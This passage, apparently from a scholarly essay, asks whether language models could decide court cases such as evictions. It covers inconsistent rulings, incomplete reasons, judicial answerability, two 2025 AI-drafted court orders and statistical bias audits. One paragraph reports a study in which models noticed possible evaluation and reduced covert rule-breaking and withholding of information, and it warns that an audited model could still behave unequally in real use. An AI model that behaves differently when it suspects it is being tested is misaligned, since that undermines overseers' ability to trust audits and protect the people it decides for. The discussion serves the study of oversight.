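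Replacing the model is likely to change more rulings than running it again. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed on 79% of the answers in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, and each agreed with Gemini 1.5 on 70% to 72%. A court that switched suppliers would therefore have reversed 21% to 30% of its rulings on these questions. Successive versions from one developer may be more alike, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme warn that developers change commercial models out of public view. Courts replace their judges too, though usually one at a time, and a new judge can read what her predecessor wrote.

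### Do stated reasons predict the next ruling?

A reason that binds should help lawyers predict the next ruling. Mayne and colleagues compare a predictor's guesses about a changed case with and without the model's explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses much the same setup. In legal terms, the test measures how much better a lawyer can predict the next ruling from a judgment than from the order alone.

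Explanations from the models that Mayne and colleagues tested helped predictors a little, letting them get about four to eleven more answers right in every hundred, depending on the model. Early experiments suggested that explanations helped more when the model expressed more confidence, so a lawyer might reasonably rely less on explanations given with less confidence.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which examined unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, found no such benefit. It tested two models from the Qwen family, and their explanations didn't help any of five predictors. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and those claims were often wrong. A dispute over the date on a notice resembles Mayne and colleagues'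 tidy lists of facts. A dispute over whether a landlord behaved reasonably is more like an open-ended prompt, so a model's reasons may be least useful as a guide in the cases where lawyers most need one.

In 2022, Peters knew of no study that compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions, so these results don't show that judges do better.

Mayne and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a model would keep to a reason it had given, because the model answered the second question without seeing its explanation of the first. GPT-5.2 said that it was following a principle of inaction and then chose to swerve to save the women, but it had no record of the principle when it made the second choice. The experiment tests whether the explanation described a stable tendency. To test commitment, a researcher would have to show the model its earlier judgment and see whether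 it followed that judgment.

### Curing the stated defect

A court can keep its commitment and still disappoint someone who relied on its reasons. The eviction judgment commits the judge to setting aside evictions when the notice is short. The landlord will probably take it to mean that he will win if he gives sixty days, but the judge never promised that. If the landlord also lacked a licence to let the flat, and that alone was enough to defeat him, he would lose even with proper notice.

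*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) examined this problem in 20 language models. The models explained refusals already made by seven fixed systems of rules, including American rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one example, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A model correctly told the family that its assets were too high. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

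An explanation avoids this only if it cites at least one fact, other than what the person is asking for, from every independent reason for the refusal. Citing one of the family's two reasons cannot be enough because they have no fact in common, though a fact they shared would have been enough. In six of the seven systems, when several reasons applied, there was almost never one that would have been enough by itself.

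The strongest commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts in 92% to 99% of refusals that had several grounds. The smallest open-weight models did so in 23% to 70%. When there were four or more independent reasons, the strongest models averaged only 84%. Telling the weaker models to list every rule that applied helped considerably.

These figures are based on a lenient test, which counts an explanation as successful if any change to the facts it cites would have reversed the refusal. Arunkumar V also took explanations that 13 of the models addressed to the applicant and made exactly the changes they proposed. The applicant then succeeded in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

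Other language models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, but this ordinary way of checking reasons revealed little about whether an applicant could use them. The best grader did very well when asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work. An appeal court that asks only whether a stated ground is legally sound would also fail to detect reasons that an applicant cannot use.

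The study doesn't show what would happen if a model had made the refusals itself. Explaining them would probably be harder, since the models in the study could read the exact rules behind each decision. Gemma-4-31B, one of the better models, fell from 97% to 58% when it had to explain refusals without seeing the rules. Human judges also give incomplete reasons, since they often decide a case on one ground and leave the others open. But a judge can warn the landlord that she has not considered his licence, and a court could require a model to give the same kind of warning.

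### Making a model's reasons bind

The obvious remedy for a model's lack of memory is to give it the court's earlier rulings as precedents. GPT-4o followed the precedent in the general's appeal, which is some reason to think this would work. It would also substitute for the self-regulation that Peters describes. Suppose the mention of two children decided the first eviction, but the model's judgment cited the notice instead. If the court put that judgment in the file for every later notice case, the notice rule might start to decide them. The next tenant might then get much the same protection, even though the model would not be adjusting its own conduct.

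The remedy has weaknesses. Someone must choose which earlier rulings to supply, and a model that can argue either side can probably distinguish any of them. A model may also follow its earlier answer without saying so, as models often did in Young's experiment with exam questions, though a court could tell the model to cite every ruling it relied on.

A firmer solution is for the court to adopt the model's reason as its own rule, which could then outlast the model that drafted it. The court could announce that any notice shorter than sixty days is invalid, and refuse to issue later rulings that depart from this without explanation. Human courts already make commitments that don't depend on one person's memory. In *New York v. United States* (1992), Justice O'Connor wrote that the federal government may not compel the states to administer a federal regulatory programme. Schauer treats this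 as a commitment of the Supreme Court, and it did not lapse when she retired.

Making rules in this way is a normal part of judging. Sherwin writes that modern judges openly admit to creating law for future cases when they explain their decisions. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) reports that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks judges have a duty to state a general norm. But Sherwin also reports Schauer's warning that judges who make rules while settling a dispute are prone to several biases, because the case in front of them distorts their view of other cases. A rule that a model wrote to fit one tenant's case could have the same fault, and the court would apply it to everyone.

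Premise 4 is therefore false of a model that a court consults afresh in every case, because the model's reasons do not constrain its next ruling. The premise is more plausible if the court keeps the model's reasons and enforces them, but people would then have to decide which reasons should become rules. They could not leave that choice to the model, because another run might produce equally good arguments for the opposite rule.

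## Who answers for the reasons

Besides binding later cases, human reasons may have another advantage that premise 4 overlooks, because a judge is answerable for them. *Answerability* means being the person whom others can call on to defend, correct or bear the consequences of the stated reasons. In the eviction case that the landlord lost, the judge's name is on the judgment, his lawyer will argue before her again, and other lawyers will hear about it if a higher court finds that she misread the statute. A language model that wrote the same page would have no reputation to lose. The judge's stated reasons needn't be her real ones, since she can answer for a rationalization as well as for an honest account of her thinking.

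### The parts of answerability

Answerability combines the ability to explain a ruling, the power to correct it, and exposure to the consequences if it is wrong. A judge usually has all three, but other people may have only some of them. A court's press officer can explain a ruling but can't change it. A retired judge can explain her old rulings and be criticized for them, but can no longer correct them. An insurer may pay for a court's mistakes without being able to explain the rulings.

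| Part | Practices that supply it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| A named author | Signed opinions and dissents | Clerks' drafts, unsigned orders |
| Someone who can explain | Questions at the hearing, requests for missing reasons | Boilerplate, no right to question a judge after judgment |
| Someone who can change her mind | Correction, reconsideration after a reversal | Reluctance to reopen finished cases |
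| Someone who bears a cost | Reversal, public criticism, discipline | Life tenure, immunity from lawsuits |

A dissenting judge also makes the majority more answerable. She has heard the same arguments, and readers will notice if the majority leaves her objection unanswered.

### How answerable human judges are

Law clerks, usually recent graduates, draft many of the opinions of American federal judges, but only the judge signs them. *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* defends this practice with three imaginary appeal judges, Ay, Bee and Cee. Readers understand that an opinion signed by Judge Cee expresses a view that all three could accept. They don't need the clerk's name, because the opinion is an institution's message and the names on it are those of the people with power over that message.

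On this view, a signature shows who could have changed the text, not who wrote it. That is enough to make the judge answerable if she really did consider changing it. But the U.S. Supreme Court settles many emergency applications with unsigned orders that give little or no explanation. The loser knows that the justices are responsible as a body, but may not know how each of them voted and has little reasoning to challenge. A judge who copies the same boilerplate about notice periods into a hundred judgments is responsible for it every time, but the hundredth landlord can't tell whether she thought about it in his case.

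The parties can rarely make a judge explain herself after judgment. In *Flannery*, Lord Justice Henry wanted a judge accused of omitting reasons to have a chance to supply them, but this gave the loser no right to question her. The most useful exchanges happen earlier, at the hearing. If the judge remarks that five days seems a small shortfall, the tenant's lawyer can explain why the statute makes no allowance for small shortfalls, and may change her mind before she rules.

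Judges also face few personal consequences for their mistakes. American federal judges serve for life unless Congress removes them, which it rarely does, and a litigant generally can't sue a judge for damages over a ruling. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this immunity to an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's petition to sterilize her fifteen-year-old daughter without holding a hearing. Judges can be disciplined, as the Virginia judge who tossed a coin was, but mainly for misconduct rather than weak reasoning. This protection is deliberate, because a judge who feared being ruined by the losing side would be tempted to favour whichever side could do her more harm.

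This leaves damage to reputation as the main penalty, and its effect is uncertain. The judges in Liu's study decided no differently when they expected law students to discuss their decisions, although that was a mild threat to their reputations. A critic of machine judges would therefore do better to emphasize a human judge's ability to listen and reconsider than her ability to suffer.

### What an appeal would supply

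A defender of parity can say that appeals would give the parties all the accountability they need. If a model misreads the notice statute, the landlord can appeal to human judges, who will hear his argument, correct the ruling and sign their reasons.

This is mostly right for questions of law, which an appeal court decides for itself, but less convincing for questions of fact. Appeal courts are reluctant to disturb a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, largely because the judge saw the witness and they didn't. Suppose a landlord says he delivered a notice in March and the tenant says it came in April. If the appeal court defers to a model's finding, no person has decided whom to believe. If it refuses to defer, it has to hear the witnesses itself, which may be a good arrangement but amounts to offering a human judge on request.

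Many losing parties never appeal, because they can't afford to or don't get permission. A human judge is at least supposed to consider their arguments, but if a model decided their cases, no person would. On appeal, the judges could explain their own ruling, but not why the model had ruled as it did.

An appeal court can also send a case back for reconsideration. A judge then rereads the file knowing what she got wrong, whereas a model starts afresh from the text the court supplies. The model may well produce a different ruling, but whoever runs it has to decide whether that text includes the landlord's objection. Much of the power to reconsider therefore belongs to the operator, whom the landlord may never meet.

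### Whether a machine could answer for itself

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that a machine judge would lack answerability even if it worked very well. He sets aside mercy and democracy and considers only the formal side of the rule of law, where a consistent machine should do best. He focuses on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's requirement that officials' decisions match the law they have announced. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a machine's rulings do match the law and that the legal reasons it gives really caused those rulings.

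Tasioulas thinks the rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's ability to weigh reasons and choose how to act. A human judge uses the same ability when she commits herself to following the law, to deciding cases in line with it, and to a particular ruling as the one the law requires. She can take responsibility for those commitments because she could have stepped back and questioned them. Current AI systems can't step back in this way, so Tasioulas concludes that they can't answer for their rulings as she can.

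Tasioulas holds that this kind of answerability is valuable in itself, since a litigant who thinks a ruling badly wrong may still be glad that a judge considered the law and stood behind her conclusion. His empirical support is thin. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even though they knew the human might make more errors. They may have hoped for mercy, or they may have overestimated how well they understood judges, as participants in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments did. Dhami herself prefers the algorithm. Tasioulas leaves open how much better a machine's decisions would have to be to outweigh the loss of answerability.

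Volokh takes the opposite view. He regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means of getting fair, sound and efficient decisions. If we found a machine's opinions more convincing than a judge's as to their fairness, and they cost less, he thinks that should be enough. His position is strong when we can check independently whether the decisions are good. We can't do that for a question such as whether a five-day shortfall should be fatal, so there it matters more that someone has considered both arguments and will defend her choice.

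Volokh's supporters can reply that people are responsible for every machine. Officials choose to install it, engineers select its training data, and somebody decides how to test it. Tasioulas accepts this but sees it as a different kind of responsibility, which those people owe to everyone the system affects rather than to one litigant. The minister who bought the system can tell the landlord that it makes few mistakes, but not why he lost, and he can't persuade her that he should have won.

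Some legal scholars argue that machine-written reasons can't be judicial reasons, however good their prose becomes. On their account, a judge's reasons explain her own decision, and the need to justify the outcome limits what she may decide. The person who decides must therefore also justify the decision, and reasons added to a finished decision are only a pretence. They conclude that a model can't write a judicial opinion because it hasn't made a judicial decision. This standard is stricter than court practice, since a judge whose clerk writes the opinion hasn't written her own justification either. If she can make the clerk's draft her own by checking and signing it, these scholars need to explain why she can't do the same with a model's draft.

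A litigant may care less about who takes the blame than about whether anyone listened. Many people would say a judge owes the parties due consideration, meaning she weighs what each has said before she decides. Tasioulas thinks reasons help assure the parties that she has done so. He compares a trial to the way free doctors treat free patients in Plato's *Laws*. The doctor questions the patient, explains the illness and persuades him to accept the treatment. Tasioulas likens machine learning systems to Plato's slave doctors, who learn by trial and error, prescribe without explanation and hurry off to the next patient.

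The comparison suits a program that produces only a risk score better than it suits a language model, which can explain a ruling at any length and answer follow-up questions. But it is unclear whether a model that does this has considered anything. If deleting the tenant's best argument from the file would have changed the ruling, the model was at least sensitive to that argument. We can't say the same of a judge who never opened the tenant's brief. But the models that Suttle and Lillis tested were also sensitive to the order of the arguments, and we wouldn't say they had considered the order as a reason. So even if a model responds to what a party said, it may not have weighed it as a reason.

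### Adopting a machine's reasons

The most promising reply to these arguments is that a person can adopt reasons that a machine wrote and answer for them. Judges already do this with clerks' drafts and with arguments in lawyers' briefs. If the eviction judge reads a model's draft, agrees that fifty-five days is too few, and sets the eviction aside for that reason, then the reason is hers. It no longer matters much that something other than that reason may have led the model to produce the draft. The landlord also has someone who can explain the ruling and correct it.

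Cofone's argument in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* is compatible with this reply, but his example shows how adoption can fail. He argues that courts and agencies still have to defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, and that AI sometimes makes this harder. His example is a self-learning program that the Dutch tax authority used for much of the 2010s to flag possibly fraudulent childcare-benefit claims. It rated some families as riskier than others based on characteristics such as dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims received no explanation of the scores, and the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

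Those officials could not have defended the suspicion against any family, because they didn't know what it was based on. A language model would have given them a paragraph about each claim. An official might have objected if the paragraph had mentioned dual nationality, but if it had mentioned missing receipts, the official would have had something to tell the family and even less reason to doubt the score. In *Reason Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) accordingly pays particular attention to chatbots that can simulate reasoning. He praises a book whose ideal is legal decision-making that AI enhances but does not replace.

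A signature counts as adoption only if the judge would have refused to sign a bad draft. She must know the file well enough to notice what the draft leaves out, since she can't learn that from the draft itself. She also needs the authority and time to reject it. A judge who has signed 500 drafts without changing a word is more likely to have stopped checking than to have received 500 excellent drafts.

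Even careful checking may not be enough in a close case. If the judge would have signed a competent draft for either party, then whatever led the model to favor one party decided the case. She could guard against this by writing down her own provisional reasons before reading the draft, or by asking for a draft for each side. Liu's experiments give some support for writing first, and also suggest that a judge who leaves the reasons to someone else may entrench her own bias. After signing, she has to be willing to defend the reason and apply it to the next tenant, without replying that the model wrote it.

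All this takes some of the time the model was supposed to save. Suppose an eviction file takes one hour to read and the judgment takes two hours to write. A model might save most of the writing time, but if the court also cuts the reading time, the judge can no longer do what adoption requires. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), which discusses arbitration and construction disputes as well as courts, identifies such hybrid decision-making as the greatest threat to adjudication because it may hollow out the idea of judgment. The risk would be especially high in a private arbitration service that sold model-drafted awards cheaply, since its low fees would depend on arbitrators spending little time on each award.

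### Two orders withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued faulty orders that their staff had prepared with the help of AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people who didn't appear in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

In New Jersey, a law student interning for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT to research a securities case. A defence lawyer wrote to the judge on July 22 to point out errors in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it the next day, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order in a case a teachers' union had brought against the state's attorney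 general. The defendants asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it.

Both judges corrected their orders faster than they explained them. Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025) reports that Wingate removed the faulty version from the public docket, refused the attorney general's request to restore it, and called the errors "clerical" without saying how they happened. He acknowledged the use of AI only in October, after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to him. A footnote in Neals's final opinion said that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". This was true, but the footnote, as he quotes it, doesn't mention ChatGPT.

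In his reply to Grassley's questions, Neals (2025) attributed the mistake to "human error" and wrote that the intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against chambers policy. Wingate (2025) blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Both accepted responsibility for the accuracy of their orders. Neals put his spoken ban on generative AI into writing, and Wingate began requiring a second clerk to review every draft before he saw it. Each judge reported taking action over the junior person's conduct, and neither mentioned any penalty for himself.

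The two letters also share several sentences almost word for word, including the statement that the draft "should have never been docketed". Each judge is answerable for that sentence, whoever wrote it, because he signed his letter.

Wingate explained that by "clerical" he meant a failure to confirm some information, not an error in the core legal reasoning or the result. If he is right, the ruling did not depend on the faulty passages, but someone reading the first order could not have known that.

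The episode gives some support to the claim that human judges are answerable. Lawyers could complain to a named judge, who corrected the order and changed how his staff worked. But signing an order had not made either judge check it closely enough, a concern that Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) also raises. It also took a senator to get a full explanation, and an ordinary landlord doesn't have that kind of influence. Lawyers can find errors like these by looking up a quotation. If a tenant's surname had influenced a draft, no lawyer could have discovered it from the text, though an audit might have revealed it.

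### What courts and legislators now require

The federal courts issued interim AI guidance on July 31, 2025, shortly after both orders had been withdrawn or replaced. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) summarizes it in a letter to Grassley. Under the guidance, judges and their staff should be wary of delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, and should independently verify anything it produces. People who use AI, and those who approve its use, are accountable for all the work it assists. They should also consider whether to disclose that use, and to whom.

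This makes clear who is responsible, but it only partly ensures that the judge has adopted the reasons as her own. She could verify every citation in a draft and still let the draft determine who wins a close case. The guidance warns against that, but the parties couldn't tell if it had happened, and they wouldn't know to ask if she didn't disclose the draft.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) will turn some of these precautions into legal duties. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Its preamble states that the final decision must remain a human activity. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against over-relying on them, and override them. Legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027.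 The Act doesn't specify how long a judge must spend on a draft before signing it, so a court could allow her to overrule the model but give her too little time to work out when she should.

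## Testing a machine judge by running its decisions again

Anyone with access to a model can test whether a surname influences its decision by changing the surname and running the file again, which nobody can do with a human judge. Some writers therefore claim that machines do better than human judges, since experiments can reveal what a machine's decision was based on, however reliable its stated reasons are.

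### Discrimination and noise

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein made the best-known argument of this kind in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). Proving that a person discriminated is hard, because she may lie about her motives or not know them. An algorithm leaves better evidence, because its builders chose what it should predict, what information it could use and which past cases it would learn from, and investigators can examine each choice. They can also give the finished algorithm an altered case and see what it does, without understanding its internal calculations. This depends on the builders keeping their records and letting others inspect them, so the claim is only that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires access.

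The argument was about programs that predict one outcome, such as whether a defendant will return to court, and it applies less well to language models. Nobody chose an outcome for the model to predict in eviction cases, and it learned from far more text than an investigator could read. But an investigator can still change the case and run the model on it again.

Sunstein (2022) also argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms eliminate *noise*, which is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same, and to that extent prevent unequal treatment. Noise is common in human courts. In a 1981 study described in a University of Chicago podcast, about 200 judges considered the same 16 imaginary cases and agreed unanimously on whether to impose prison in only three. Engstrom (2024) reports in *The Automated State* that some American officials grant 10% of the disability claims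 they hear and others 90%. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can also perpetuate discrimination, and according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he would use cost-benefit tests to decide where they belong.

The claim about noise is true of a fixed formula, which gives the same defendant the same score every time. Sunstein seems to have had such formulas in mind, since *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), an essay on the Blog of the APA, treats algorithms as a modern form of statistical prediction. But Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a language model can rule differently on identical files. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes Sunstein and his co-authors Kahneman and Sibony for glossing over how AI works when they suggest that it could remove noise. A court could reduce a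 model's noise by running each file a hundred times and adopting the majority ruling. If it doesn't, it can still measure the noise, which it has to account for when looking for bias.

### An audit of the eviction file

Suppose a court wants to know whether the tenant's circumstances affect a model's ruling. It keeps the model's version, instructions and randomness setting the same throughout, since changing any of them could change the ruling. It prepares two copies of the file with the same fifty-five-day notice, sixty-day statute and legal arguments. In one, the tenant has lost her job and has two children at the local school. In the other, she has a good salary and lives alone. Someone checks that no letter from the school remains in the second copy and that the two copies are about the same length, in case length affects the ruling.

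The court decides in advance how many times to run each copy and what to count. Each run starts afresh, so the model has no record of the other copy. The court ignores the written reasons for now. It counts how many rulings set the eviction aside for each copy and compares the two totals.

The number of runs depends on how small a difference the court wants to detect. Researchers commonly use a 5% significance level, which means that if the tenant's circumstances make no difference, the test will wrongly report one about 5% of the time. They also commonly aim for 80% power, which means that if there is a difference of the chosen size, the test will detect it 80% of the time. Let p and q be the shares of runs that set the eviction aside for the two copies. Each copy then needs about this many runs:

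7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

The number 7.85 comes from the two standards. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 runs for each copy, because the part in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.2475, or 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.0025.

| First copy: evictions set aside | Second copy: evictions set aside | Runs needed for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
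| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many decisions. Still, a court could run a model 3,120 times far more easily than it could recruit 3,120 judges. With 16 judges for each copy, about as many as Spamann and Klöhn had for each general, a study can reliably detect only a difference of around 50 percentage points. So machines have a very large advantage when somebody has thought to test the factor in question.

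### From one file to many

The 3,120 runs all use one file, so their results are precise but apply only to that file. The children may affect the decision here because the tenant's lawyer dwells on their school, but have no effect in a file that mentions them once. If the landlord had given only two days' notice, the model might set the eviction aside every time, and the audit would find that no factor made a difference. Running the same file more times won't solve this problem. To find out how a model treats tenants in general, the court needs to test it on many different files.

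In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues audited seven language models this way. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans and admit students. For each factor being tested, software wrote two versions of up to 2,500 files, one that emphasized the factor and one that removed it, and the model decided each version once. The researchers then took only the files on which the two decisions differed and tested whether the model favored one version more often than the other.

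In one test, the versions of a loan application differed by a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the first and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the second. The eviction judge likewise treated a five-day shortfall as fatal or trivial depending on the tenant. When the loan decision changed between versions, the model cited religion as a consideration only 12.4% of the time, so religion's silent influence was about 0.03.

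Arcuschin and colleagues also automated the choice of factors by having a language model read 30 files from each set, without seeing the decisions, and suggest what might affect them. The audits found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as those involving gender and race. They also found some that nobody had looked for, including the applicant's command of English and the formality of her writing, which could matter to tenants who write to the court without a lawyer. Here "bias" means only a systematic effect on decisions, so someone still has to judge whether the effect is improper.

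Testing many factors produces false alarms. If a court tested a hundred irrelevant factors at the 5% level, about five would seem to matter. Arcuschin and colleagues correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of factors. With that correction for a hundred factors, the eviction audit would need about 3,700 runs instead of 1,560. Even so, about a third of the biases they report are uncertain, because the range of plausible sizes for each includes zero.

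### What an audit can miss

An audit can detect the effect of a factor only if it varies that factor. A program that reads the files and suggests factors to vary may suggest a tenant's formal prose, but probably not the order of the exhibits or a line in the court's instructions to the model. Some factors may matter only in combination, such as a foreign surname on a badly written brief. An audit can also miss the effect of a factor it does vary. One designed to detect an effect of five percentage points will usually miss an effect of two, which across 50,000 eviction cases amounts to a thousand households.

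Even a factor that the audit finds may not explain a particular loss. Suppose the model sets the eviction aside in 55% of runs for the unemployed mother and 50% for the tenant with a salary. If we make the simplest assumption, that a salary only ever hurts, it made the difference in five of every 50 losses by salaried tenants, and a tenant who lost can't tell whether hers was one of them. The loan audit has the same problem. A rough calculation from its published significance level suggests that around 350 of the 2,500 decisions changed with the sentence about religion, about 225 in favour of the minority applicant and 130 against. Many of those changes were probably noise, so even an applicant whose decision changed couldn't be sure that religion was the cause.

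This limit matters less when the effect is large. Suppose the court reran the tenant's own file, and she lost every time it included her salary and won every time the salary was removed. She would then know what decided her case, which no litigant can learn about a human judge.

A litigant can run her case again, however, only if the company that owns the model gives her access. The company may replace the version that decided her case before she can have it tested, or claim that its workings are a trade secret. Engstrom observes that much of the opacity of automated government is legal rather than technical, and that lawmakers often intended it. How easily a model can be audited therefore depends partly on contracts and statutes.

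A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a study of covert actions by models, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The models often wrote in their chains of thought that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. The study did not involve evictions, and a model that favours some surnames need not be hiding anything. But a model that has learned to be careful about race in obvious tests of discrimination could pass an audit and still treat real tenants unequally.

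One copy of a file gives the model no sign that another exists, so the main risk is that the file looks artificial enough to reveal the test. The software in the loan audit sometimes produced unlikely applicants, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. A court could reduce this risk by making small changes to real files from closed cases and mixing them with its ordinary work. Judges in experiments also know they are being tested, though usually not for what.

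Another approach is to have software mark the passages that influenced the model. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested two such tools on a model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. They measured how well the marked passages alone supported the prediction, and how much removing them weakened it. One tool, MaRC, scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these measures, against 0.25 and 0.45 for passages marked at random.

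A legal expert then read only the marked passages from ten cases. In seven of the ten, MaRC's passages neither supported the finding of a violation nor gave enough information to reach it. The other tool's passages did neither in nine. In a Russian eviction case, it marked fragments such as "gift . b . annulment" and "the neighbours . 11 . on 5". A second expert, who marked the same ten cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs that formed a coherent account.

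The program may have relied on patterns of words that mean nothing in law, or the tools may have failed to find what it relied on. Namazov and colleagues can't say which, partly because their numerical measures ranked the tools differently. The result comes from ten cases, one expert evaluator and an older kind of program that writes no reasons, so it may not carry over to a modern language model. It does show that an explanation can score well on tests of faithfulness and still be useless to a litigant.

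### Whether the stated reasons still matter

An audit can also test a stated reason. If a model writes that it set the eviction aside because the notice was five days short, the auditor can change the notice to sixty days and run the file again. If the model now upholds the eviction, the short notice did affect the ruling. If removing the children from the file changes nothing, leaving them out of the stated reason was not misleading. The result is harder to interpret if the model still sets the eviction aside with the corrected notice. The landlord may also have lacked a licence, in which case correcting the notice alone would not change the ruling even if the model had relied on both defects.

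In this way, an audit can give people grounds to believe a reason when they would otherwise have none. A critic might answer that the written reason is then unnecessary, since the runs would have produced the same totals if the model had written nothing, and the auditor could have used a clerk's list of likely factors to decide what to vary. The written reason does add very little to a thorough audit as evidence of what influenced the model's decision.

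The written reasons still have other uses. The audit may establish that the model treats fifty-five days differently from sixty, but it can't establish that the statute requires this. A model that misreads the statute in the same way every time would pass an audit for consistency and for bias. A table of outcomes also gives the landlord no legal ground to appeal against and the next tenant's lawyer no rule to hold the court to.

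Audits and reasons therefore provide answers to different questions, so a defender of parity can't simply substitute one for the other. The ability to audit a model also doesn't support premise 3, because it makes it easier to find out how faithful the model's reasons are without making them more faithful. If the court finds that a tenant's surname affects the model and keeps using the model anyway, the next judgment will be as misleading as the last.

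Human judges can also be tested to some extent. The 1981 study tested them as a group, and statisticians can analyse the record of a judge who has decided thousands of bail applications. But they can't change one fact in a case and keep the rest the same, so they have to separate her prejudices from real differences between the cases. If a judge has decided only four evictions, they have almost nothing to analyse.

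### Deference to audited systems

If audits are better evidence than written reasons, the law might give them more weight. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes this for American government agencies and calls it "deference to audit". He rejects making agencies explain their AI-assisted decisions in the traditional way, because he thinks that would invite rationalization and show only that an agency "can tell a good story about the system's outputs". He adds that human officials also give pretextual reasons, though the problem may be worse with AI.

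Under his proposal, an agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it relies on. The dossier would record what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how it fails under stress, who is responsible for it and every change made to it. An update that significantly altered outcomes, or the factors behind them, would require notice and an explanation. Independent auditors would check the work. If the agency had done all this, a court would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable; otherwise, the court would be more sceptical.

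A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. Where trade secrets are involved, Caputo would let the challenger's experts see confidential material under a court order, and he thinks a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. He also wants auditors to check whether the deciding factors given in an explanation match the system's behaviour in similar cases, as in the sixty-day notice test. Human reviewers would be checked too. An official who approves the system's recommendations faster than she could have read the files, or who never rejects one, is probably not reviewing them.

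The proposal gives agencies a good reason to pay for audits, but it burdens the people who can least afford to challenge them. If an agency that allocates public housing has tested its system for bias by race, sex and age, a tenant who suspects that the system penalizes clumsy English must overcome a presumption in the agency's favour. To do that, she needs access to the right version of the system, a few hundred comparable files and a statistician. At an assumed ten cents each, the 3,120 runs in the eviction audit would cost $312, but her lawyer and expert would cost far more. A court could help by making the agency run, at its own expense, any reasonable test that a challenger proposes.

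The idea is also harder to apply to courts than to agencies. A judge who reviews an agency belongs to a different institution and has no stake in its software. If a court system bought a model to decide evictions, its appeal judges would be presuming that their own system was reasonable. They would need outside auditors even more than an agency does, and they would still have to decide questions of law themselves, since an audit can't settle those.

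## Systems whose stated reasons are the decision procedure

Some programs decide by working through reasons and then print the steps they took, so nobody needs an audit to show that their stated reasons are the real ones. The oldest of these programs apply statutes that programmers have rewritten as rules.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated most of a controversial 1981 statute into Prolog, a programming language whose rules take the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote the rules for about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months, without a lawyer's help. The complete Act needed about 500 rules. On a small computer, the group ran about 150 of them, which dealt with acquiring citizenship.

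Under the Act's first clause, a child born in the United Kingdom is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or has settled there. In the demonstration, a user asks whether Peter is a British citizen. The program works backwards from that conclusion to the conditions that would establish it, and prompts the user for any missing facts. When prompted for the name of Peter's father, the user can type "why" to see the rules that make the father relevant. After the program concludes that Peter is a citizen, the user can type "how" to see the rule it applied and the conditions it found satisfied. The user can then ask "how" about each condition in turn, tracing the answer back to the facts they entered.

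The program answers yes because it has found a chain of rules leading from the facts to the conclusion, and "how" displays that chain, with no separate procedure for writing reasons.

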